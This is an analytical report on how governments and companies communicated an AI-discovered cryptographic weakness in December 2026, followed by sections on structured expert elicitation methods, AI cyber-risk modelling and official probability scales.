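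On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices. It wrote that the attack had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin joked in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that using the attack would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. WIRED was already trying to correct "doomsday rumors" that Monday, in a post reproduced in Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

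On Wednesday the NSA urged national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The opening of its advisory, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), cites "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the calmer joint statement. That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organizations to switch "as soon as possible".

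Monday's paper was about the new encryption methods, and Wednesday's warning was about the old ones they are meant to replace. Anyone who took them for a single discovery could conclude that the old methods were failing and the new ones were no better. Even two specialist reporters, Matishak and Martin (2026), wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's paper.

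On Thursday British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in use, and said it posed "no immediate threat". That evening NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The sentence expressing that confidence didn't mention the undisclosed discovery, which was what people were worried about.

Meanwhile, reporting had broadened the warning. The agencies had referred to "some cryptography currently in use", but *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) began by reporting that the government had said AI was getting closer to cracking the encryption behind "all of modern life".

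On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's new standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The White House shared their statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, about cooperation with the companies. An unnamed official told Caputo and colleagues that nobody needed to hoard food and that "the world is not ending."

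### How both statements could be true

The NSA's advice was for the people who own, run or supply the government's classified and military networks. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he doesn't much care who can read his Amazon purchases by then. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and keep them until somebody finds a way to read them, which is called "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA wrote that adversaries were already doing this.

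The effect of a secret's lifetime is easy to work out. Suppose attackers will first be able to read the old encryption A years from now, and a message sent m years from now has to stay secret for S years after that. The message is exposed too soon if

m + S > A

so its owner has to switch to new encryption within A − S years. Say A is 15, an invented figure. A shop whose records matter for 2 years then has 13 years to switch. For a 75-year secret the answer is minus 60, which means the owner is already far too late and hands adversaries more material every day. The NSA can call that a significant threat while the shop faces no immediate one.

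If A is 3, however, the shop has only a year. The official statements gave no way to tell 3 from 15.

Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, considers recorded traffic less of a concern for short-lived uses such as signing in to a bank account. A forged login is useful only while the bank still accepts that kind of signature. Bitcoin is an exception because one signature key can protect the same coins for many years. Tsai quotes a report that the owners of four wallets, untouched since bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to a newer address format within hours of the government's warning.

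The wording made the warnings harder to interpret. "Not an immediate and widespread threat" rules out only a threat that is both. The threat could still be immediate for a few valuable targets, or reach everybody in five years. The British phrase "no immediate threat" also rules out the first of these. The NSA used "significant threat" to cover both the new discoveries and the older worry about quantum computers, so readers could not tell how much of the threat was new.

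It was also not obvious who should act. The NSA addressed national security systems but added that nearly every part of modern technology depends on cryptography. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was clearer. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and recommended "a measured approach" for most others (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

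### What "broken" might mean

The agencies and companies did not name the affected algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that they also did not say whether the discoveries weaken the algorithms or break them completely. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Outside experts therefore tried to infer the problem from the NSA's technical guidance. The NSA had told operators to remove several methods and accepted RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack needed no quantum computer. Bellovin also thought some curves were vulnerable, and inferred from the NSA's acceptance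 of RSA that AI had made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, whom the companies or the government had briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected RSA too.

The guidance is weaker evidence than these readings suggest. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA had not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems, so it might have listed them for that reason alone. Bellovin himself notes that the 3,072-bit minimum is not new.

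*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was "broken". Schneier warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. They call a method broken if an attack takes less computation than the method was designed to require, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

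The best publicly known attack on a curve like P-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would need about 11 trillion years. If a new attack took 2<sup>100</sup> steps, the same computer would need about 40,000 years, and if it took 2<sup>80</sup>, about two weeks. Cryptographers could call the curve "broken" in either case, so the word is as vague here as "serious possibility" was in 1951, and the people hearing it had money at stake.

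VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. An attack that runs on an ordinary computer therefore seems unlikely, but the description would fit one that takes a supercomputer two weeks, or a much harder one.

### What bitcoin's fall can show

Bitcoin's price was the most sensitive public measure of the alarm, because owners prove ownership of their coins with signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. The November 4 figure below is derived from Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026), and the December 2 figure from the percentage fall in Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026).

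| Date | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|
| November 4 | About $82,000 |
| Late December 2 | About $59,000 |
| December 3, lowest reported | $50,926 |
| December 3, later that day | $51,912 |
| December 5, early | Below $41,000 |

More than half of the $41,000 fall came before Thursday, although the agencies published nothing until Wednesday. Rumors about AI and encryption may explain part of the November decline, but a four-week fall in price can have many causes.

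Thursday's drop of about $7,000 is easier to connect with the warning. Causa Markets reports that stocks were flat and gold rose, so investors were not selling everything. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) quotes James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares, who thought fears after the NSA's call were driving the selling "in significant part". But by then investors had also heard from the eight companies and from Prince, who had written, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) calls "not very clear".

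Bitcoin fell about another $11,000 between Thursday and early Saturday, although the NSA issued no comparable new warning. By then, experts' guesses were circulating and forced selling had begun. Exchanges automatically close the positions of traders who bet with borrowed money once their losses grow too large, and they closed more than $2.2 billion worth in 24 hours. The bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 bitcoin forecast to $100,000, reasoning that a network with no one in charge might be slow to upgrade its encryption.

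So the government's warning probably caused much of Thursday's fall and contributed to the rest, but it did not cause the whole decline. The fall also doesn't prove that investors overreacted, because bitcoin is worth less if thieves may one day forge its signatures, and nobody outside a small group could say how much less. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Caputo and colleagues write that they "soared", but give no figures.

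### Deadlines and costs

The December warnings changed the pace of a move to post-quantum cryptography that was already speeding up. President Trump had signed an order on June 22, and two days later the White House budget director sent agencies instructions for carrying it out (Vought 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

| Who has to switch | Deadline before December | Change after the warnings |
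|---|---|---|
| National security systems | New purchases from January 1, 2027, everything by 2035 | "Immediately accelerate" |
| Federal agencies' most important systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | NIST promised a faster timetable |
| Federal contractors | December 31, 2030, under proposed rules | None reported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Several years out" | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |

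The dates for national security systems come from Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, and the contractors' date comes from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Reporters disagree about how far the June order moved the federal deadline. Otto writes that it moved the whole deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that agencies still had until 2035 to finish and that the earlier dates covered only their most important systems. Google had already set itself a target of 2029.

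Soghoian expects a rushed migration to cost far more than a planned one and to knock some important systems offline, but he gives no figure. The NSA warned that waiting also has costs, because anyone who buys equipment with the old encryption now may have to replace it early.

The relevant cost is only the extra cost of going faster. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attack before the old deadlines would do $500 billion of damage. Speeding up the most sensitive systems costs an extra $1 billion and averts 15 percent of the damage, and speeding up everything else costs another $4 billion and averts a further 5 percent. The break-even probabilities are

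1 / (0.15 × 500) = 1.3 percent

for the sensitive systems and

4 / (0.05 × 500) = 16 percent

for the rest. An official who thinks an early attack has a 5 percent chance should hurry the first group and leave the second on its old schedule. Horne's advice fits this pattern, and NIST also told organizations to put high-risk and critical systems first. The eight companies' "as soon as possible" makes no such distinction.

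### Secrecy against clarity

There was a good reason to keep the algorithms secret. Searching for a new attack is expensive and usually fails, but a rival who knows that one exists, and where, can fund the search with much more confidence. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and that the administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

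But the government had already revealed that there was something to find, and its guidance led experts to a short list within a day. The public had only guesses because, according to Soghoian, the people who knew the details had promised to keep quiet and most academic cryptographers were silent.

Officials could have withheld the method and still described the danger, as they could have in 2002 when they withheld the odds of a smallpox attack. They might have written that criminals were very unlikely to be able to use the discoveries before 2029, that a foreign government might do so sooner, and that they had only moderate confidence in these dates. A published scale of terms would have defined "very unlikely". They could also have said whether the problem affected stored secrets, signatures or both.

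Publishing a date would tell adversaries roughly how hard the attack is. If the true date was close, it could also have encouraged attackers and frightened bank customers. The agencies may also have had no date to give, because it depends on how quickly AI improves. If so, they could have said that, and readers would have known to expect revisions. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, gave a hint when they moved their own migration to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can't tell whether they moved it because they expect attacks soon or because new companies can replace their systems easily.

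On Saturday the companies disclosed that the weaknesses were unrelated to Monday's lattice papers. The government could have published this on Wednesday without helping an attacker. Haste may partly explain why it didn't. The companies and the government had been talking since the summer, but according to VandeHei, the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

### What would settle the question

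As of December 6, nobody outside the secret discussions could tell whether the government had overreacted. Even ten years without the harm it had warned of would not prove that it had, because the warning might have led people to switch encryption in time.

The most useful disclosure would be how many steps the new attacks take and when the agencies and companies thought, in December, that somebody could carry them out. If they expected ordinary internet traffic to stay safe for another ten years, telling every organization to switch as soon as possible was excessive, though the NSA was still right to advise protecting secrets that must be kept for 75 years. If they thought a well-funded attacker might succeed within a year, the reassurance was a mistake.

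Soghoian raises a different possibility, that the NSA had found the same weaknesses long before and kept them secret to read other people's messages. He offers no evidence for this. If he is right, the government's underreaction began years earlier, when there was still time for a slow and cheap migration. NIST's new timetable for retiring the old methods may provide the first real clue, because it will have to include dates.

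## How to ask experts for risk estimates

In 1976 most of the government's flu advisers had odds in mind, but nobody asked for them at the meeting where they recommended making the vaccine. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgments from several experts and combining them. Engineers have used it to assess nuclear plants, and climate scientists have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The experts all answer the same question, and their answers show how much they disagree, but the procedure cannot supply knowledge that they lack.

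### From question to published range

The organizers first define a checkable event with a time limit. "A major AI cyberattack" is too vague, but "a cyberattack that cuts power to a million Americans for 24 hours before the end of 2027" is clear enough. Careful definitions can still leave gaps. In the 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Noetel and colleagues counted losses of $100 million to $10 billion as "severe" and losses above $100 billion as "catastrophic", so a $50 billion loss fit neither category.

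The organizers ask about likelihood and severity separately. The AI experts in that study separated the two by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

Each expert then writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before hearing anyone else's, so that a senior or confident speaker can't set the range for everyone. A facilitator shows the group how far the answers differ, and the experts exchange reasons. Sometimes they find they were answering different questions. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated a study of ransomware attacks with AI models in place of the human panel, and the models' answers to one question differed systematically from the panel's. Lorenz and Fritz traced the difference to ambiguous wording and got consistent estimates after clarifying the question.

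Finally, the experts revise their estimates privately, and the organizers combine them and publish the result with the individual answers and reasons, because an average can hide disagreement. If nine experts say 2 percent and one says 40 percent, the average is about 6 percent, a figure none of them gave.

### Delphi, IDEA, Sheffield and Cooke

This procedure has several versions. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five for health care decisions, which had no firm guidance on which to use. Four of the best known differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and who decides the final number.

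| Method | Contact between experts | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written exchanges over several rounds | Usually the average or median of the last round |
| IDEA | Private estimates, open discussion, private revision | Average, sometimes weighted |
| Sheffield | Private estimates, then a guided discussion | One judgment that the whole group accepts |
| Cooke | Little or none | Average weighted by each expert's test results |

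The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. IDEA stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Its discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the lowest and highest values separately is supposed to make people less overconfident.

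Under the Sheffield method, the group tries to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. This gives a decision-maker a single judgment and the group's shared reasons for it. But Hanea and Nane (2021) warn in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that dominant personalities can sway any group discussion, and the agreed judgment doesn't show a dissenter's estimate.

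### How Cooke's method weights experts

In Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, the organizers test experts on questions from their own field. The organizers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. Across the questions, 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45 percent between the lowest and middle values, 45 percent between the middle and highest values, and 5 percent above the highest.

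Suppose that expert A answers ten test questions, and that the truth falls once in the lowest bin, four times in the second, five times in the third and never in the highest. Cooke's method measures the mismatch between these shares and the expected ones:

T = 2 × 10 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)] = 1.50

The empty bin adds nothing. According to the chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom, a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68 percent of the time, so A's calibration score is 0.68.

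Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward uselessly wide ranges. The method therefore also gives each expert an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow, and multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. In this invented panel, each expert's ranges are equally wide and centered on the middle value.

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration score | Share of plausible values inside the 90 percent range | Information score | Weight |
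|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 40 percent | 0.55 | 49 percent |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 20 percent | 1.15 | 47 percent |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 8 percent | 1.96 | 4 percent |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the true value fell outside them half the time. The calibration scores differ by a factor of nearly 50 and the information scores by a factor of less than 4, so C's narrow ranges can't make up for the misses.

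Now suppose the organizers ask how many days a city would be without power after a cyberattack, and experts A, B and C give average answers of 4, 6 and 30 days. Equal weights give 13 days, while Cooke's weights give about 6. The full method can also drop experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The organizers choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel its best score on the test questions. Without C, the answer is 5 days. But C might have noticed something the others missed, which is a reason to publish C's estimate and argument as well.

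The value of testing experts depends heavily on the test questions. Hanea and Nane recommend questions on the same subject and in the same format as the real ones, with answers that will be known soon after the session, for example from an official report published the following month. Such questions can be written for cybercrime losses, but there is no close equivalent for the loss of human control over AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are well calibrated on short, clear questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

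### Tests of the methods

Experts need testing. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found that 75 percent of 453 experts in 45 studies had calibration scores below 0.05.

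The evidence that Cooke's weights improve the combined estimate is positive, but it is weaker when panels are scored on questions that weren't used to set the weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 32 of the 33 studies when the same questions were used for weighting and scoring. When they set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and scored the panels on the rest, weighted panels did better in 26 of the 33. Luck alone would produce at least that many wins about once in a thousand times. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, a critic of the method, found 9 wins in 14 studies, and luck would produce at least that many about 21 percent of the time.

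The weighted panels scored better mainly because their ranges were narrower. On the questions held back, they were about twice as informative as equally weighted panels, but their calibration score was only about 75 percent as high. An official who mainly fears an outcome outside the stated range may therefore prefer equal weights. Cooke was also testing his own method, though he and his colleagues had made the data from earlier studies available for others to check. Even the questions held back were test questions, and researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions they assembled the panel to answer.

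Another weakness, according to Calleo, is that the usual score treats test questions as independent, even though organizers often ask for the same quantity in several places. If they ask about terrorist attacks in eight regions and attacks surge worldwide, that one surprise can count as eight mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, a threshold meant to reject 5 percent of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. In a real study of political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, yet the method gave one of them 98 percent of the weight.

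Researchers have also tested IDEA against real outcomes. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people in eight groups made estimates about 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were nearly always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and the discussion round improved them further. The Sheffield method has much less evidence of this kind. IDEA with equal weights is probably the safest choice for a danger with few good test questions. Organizers who can write good test questions should publish both the weighted and the unweighted results.

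### Protecting the panel

Calculating correctly from a panel's estimates won't help if all its members have the same interests or the same reasons to keep quiet. The evidence for the usual safeguards against this is uneven, and much of it comes from individual cases.

**Outsiders.** Neustadt and Fineberg wrote in *Reflections* that panels of specialists who have known each other for years tend toward "group think" and overselling. They wanted scientists from outside the field to check the specialists' logic, and a separate group of experienced administrators to judge whether a plan would work. For biological misuse of AI, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends including biosecurity experts, people who understand biological weapons, and people who work on defenses. The reef study supports pooling varied opinions but doesn't show how many outsiders a panel needs.

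In an anonymous survey, some of the 1976 advisers gave numbers that they had not offered at their meeting. This suggests that anonymity makes people more candid, but it doesn't show that their estimates become more accurate.

**Disclosure of interests.** Noetel's team warned that some panelists might work for organizations with a commercial or political interest in AI. It published only the panel's combined answers, which limits any one person's influence but prevents readers from checking whether company employees gave lower estimates than other panelists. Organizers could withhold names and still report the results by type of employer. Disclosure helps readers judge a panel, but there is little reason to think it corrects the estimates by itself.

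**Distance from the sponsor.** An Australian bank paid for Noetel's study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the data or their interpretation. A panel's sponsor can reasonably choose the subject and the deadline, but it should not pick the experts, see individual answers or decide whether to publish. The suspicion that the White House pressured the smallpox advisers in 2002 shows why such rules matter, though no trial appears to have measured how much they improve estimates.

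**Separating estimators from advocates**

Sencer in 1976 and the blood banks in 1983 each described a risk while arguing for a policy. In both cases it would have been better for one group to estimate the risk and another to recommend what to do. The evidence for this is again historical, not experimental. Advocates can also end up among the estimators by volunteering for a panel. Noetel's team acknowledged that people who nominate themselves may be unusually worried about AI, and that respondents rated the risks in their own specialties, where they may worry most. Of 826 experts the team invited directly or through colleagues, 20 percent completed the survey.

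Experts do change their estimates when they get relevant evidence. The forecasters who saw the 2025 trial of novices in a laboratory cut their median estimate of the outbreak risk by a third. But organizers who survey experts in repeated rounds have to watch who leaves, because if the least worried people drop out, the panel's average rises even if nobody changes their mind. In Noetel's study, 79 percent of the experts completed all three rounds.

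### Breaking cyberattacks into steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the most detailed attempts to apply these methods to AI. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments. In each model,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

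In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups and the damage per success by a fifth each, and the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, these four modest increases together more than triple the expected damage, to $32.4 million.

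The researchers also split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and asked the experts how likely each step was to succeed if the one before it had succeeded. To link these chances to AI progress, they showed the experts a task from a standard hacking test and asked how much an AI that could solve it would help attackers. An earlier trial, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had done this for only one step, developing and deploying malware.

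The larger project shows how demanding the work is. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine agreed to take part. They used the IDEA method, with superforecasters leading the discussion. One ransomware model required estimates of 10 quantities at five levels of AI ability, so each expert made up to 50 estimates per round. The human panel covered only that model. For the rest, the team used AI systems in place of the experts, and a human specialist checked their answers for implausible values.

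In the models, AI already increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their findings about disagreement are more useful. The human experts differed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. A larger survey that reported only averages would have hidden this.

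Multiplying the steps together can also mislead. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and noted that most models treat their estimates as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI is strong, with an 80 percent chance of success at each of four steps, or weak, with a 20 percent chance. The average is 50 percent per step, and multiplying four of those gives 6 percent. The true chance of completing the attack is

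0.5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> + 0.5 × 0.2<sup>4</sup> = 0.21

or 21 percent, more than three times as high. Asking for each step's chance given success in the earlier ones avoids this error, but only if the experts really take the condition into account.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model covers only the attacks somebody thought to include, so its total is more likely to be too low than too high. They suggest building several models and checking whether the models rank precautions in the same order, even if their dollar figures differ.

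AI panels would make this much cheaper. When Lorenz and Fritz asked two leading AI models to predict how well other AI systems would do on three hacking tests, the predictions closely tracked the real results, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time. In Murray and colleagues' project, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of human experts, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. AI panels may help find unclear questions and update estimates between human rounds. They are a poor replacement for people when the question is how dangerous AI is, because AI systems would be assessing themselves.

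### A model questionnaire

This draft concerns AI-assisted attacks on the US power grid. The event is a cyberattack that cuts electricity to at least one million people in the United States for at least 24 hours between January 1 and December 31, 2027, according to a federal report published by the end of 2028. The organizers would fill in the bracketed words.

1. **Interests.** Who employs you? Do you have funding or investments connected with AI or electricity? Have you publicly supported or opposed AI regulation?
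2. **Test questions.** Here are ten quantities that official reports will publish within two months. For each, give the values that you think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below.
3. **Likelihood.** What is the chance of the event? Give your lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates. Answer once assuming that attackers have no AI able to complete [a named simulated attack] without human help, and once assuming that they have one.
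4. **Steps.** Under each assumption, how many serious attempts do you expect in 2027? What is the chance that an attempt gets into a power company's network? If it does, what is the chance that it reaches the control systems? If it reaches them, what is the chance that it causes a blackout of this size?
5. **Severity.** If the event happens, how many people will lose power, for how many days, and at what total cost? For each, give the lowest and highest plausible values, your best guess, and your confidence that the truth lies between the extremes.
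6. **Precaution.** How would your answers to questions 3 and 5 change if [a named safeguard] were in force from January 1?
7. **Evidence.** What could happen by June 30, 2027, that would double your estimate of the likelihood? What would halve it?
8. **Reasons.** What is the best argument for your estimate, and what is the best argument that it is wrong?

Question 3 leaves out whether AI caused the blackout, because investigators often can't separate AI's contribution from that of the people using it. The facilitator can check each expert's answers to questions 3 and 4 against each other. If an expert expects ten attempts and gives chances of 30, 20 and 10 percent for the three steps, those answers imply a 0.6 percent chance per attempt, or about 6 percent for the year. If the same expert answered 1 percent to question 3, the facilitator should ask why. In question 7, each expert answers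 Alexander's question.

### Blind spots, false precision and speed

Averaging experts' estimates cancels out the mistakes they make separately, but not the ones they share. Suppose each expert's estimate is typically off by 10 points, and half of the variance comes from a shared mistake. A panel of nine is then typically off by about 7.5 points and a panel of a thousand by 7.1, so adding more of the same kind of expert to the nine hardly helps. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the virologists overestimated the novices' success more than any other group of forecasters, so a panel of only virologists would have done worse than a mixed one. Outsiders and test questions can reveal some shared mistakes, but no method is guaranteed to find them all.

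Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of AI extinction estimates also applies to estimates collected from experts through a careful procedure, because they are still guesses. Some experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy. Organizers can reduce that danger by rounding the result and publishing the range of answers, for instance "about 5 percent, with individual answers from 1 to 20 percent".

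Time is a more serious problem. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and a US study of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. In 1976 only two weeks passed between the advisers' meeting and Ford's announcement. But Hanea and Nane describe workshops that last from half a day to three days, and writing down a private estimate takes minutes. At the March 10 meeting, Sencer could have collected estimates on slips of paper, read out the range, asked for the best arguments for the highest and lowest, and collected a second set of estimates before the meeting ended.

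The validation studies didn't test anything that quick, so officials should treat such a result as provisional and start a fuller study at once. They would have had time for one in 1976, because the injections began more than six months after the meeting.

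## How to carry estimates into statements and decisions

Even a good estimate can fail to reach the person who has to decide. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 percent. They told President John F. Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable. Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. In 1977 the general was still troubled that he hadn't insisted on figures.

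### Three official scales

Governments now try to prevent such misunderstandings by giving each phrase a fixed meaning. US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that is often called ICD 203. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British version, the "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, follows the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). The IPCC ranges below are those listed by Wintle and colleagues.

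| US intelligence | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | More likely than not: over 50% |
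| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Virtually certain: over 99% |

The scales label the same probability differently. A 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 5 percent chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so it has no phrase for a 7 percent chance, for example.

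In 1976 most flu advisers had in mind a probability of 2 to 20 percent, which runs from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely" on the US scale. Sencer's "strong possibility" is not on any of the three scales, but an older UK government guide to terrorism alerts used the phrase to define its "substantial" level, "a strong possibility" of an attack.

None of the scales is much use for rare disasters. Britain's national risk assessment covers dangers with a chance as low as 1 in 100,000 a year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The yardstick's lowest phrase covers both that chance and a chance of 5 percent, which is 5,000 times as high. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments estimate a percentage for accidents and severe weather, but the scores for terrorism and cyberattacks come from the yardstick. An official also couldn't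 learn from any phrase on today's US scale whether a chance is above 0.2 percent, one of the thresholds that mattered for smallpox vaccination in 2002.

The standards also separate likelihood from confidence in the evidence. US analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on their information, the rigor of their analysis and how complex and changeable the situation is. The US rules grew partly out of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University.

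Analysts don't always follow the rules for expressing uncertainty. The US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a likelihood scale, but Friedman and colleagues found that its key judgments used none of the scale's terms and gave only confidence levels. A former analyst who worked on thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a "tiny percentage" used the official framework. *Confident, likely, or both* notes similar criticism that IPCC authors apply their terms inconsistently.

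### Whether readers follow the scales

Readers mostly ignore a scale unless the numbers appear beside the phrase they define. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports, in experiments that Wintle and colleagues describe. Without a scale, people's best guesses at a phrase's meaning fell within the official range 21 percent of the time. Adding a link to the scale made no real difference (19 percent), but printing the range beside the phrase raised the figure to 30 percent. In a related survey, people opened the link only one time in eight.

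Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They showed 924 people eight sentences from intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase meant. They measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent. An answer of 1 to 15 percent shares 10 points with that range, and the two together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53 percent.

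| How readers saw the numbers | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32 percent | 59 percent |
| Link to a table | 39 percent | 64 percent |
| Pop-up over the phrase | 40 percent | 65 percent |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66 percent | 82 percent |

The participants were volunteers from the public, mostly Australians, and some of those who saw the numbers in brackets may have just copied them. Copying would be good enough for a minister, since the aim is for the reader to end up with the writer's number.

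When a statement gives a probability as both a number and a word, the number should probably come first. The European food safety *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". People tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the edge of what was possible when the word came first, but their answers spread fairly evenly around the correct one when the number came first.

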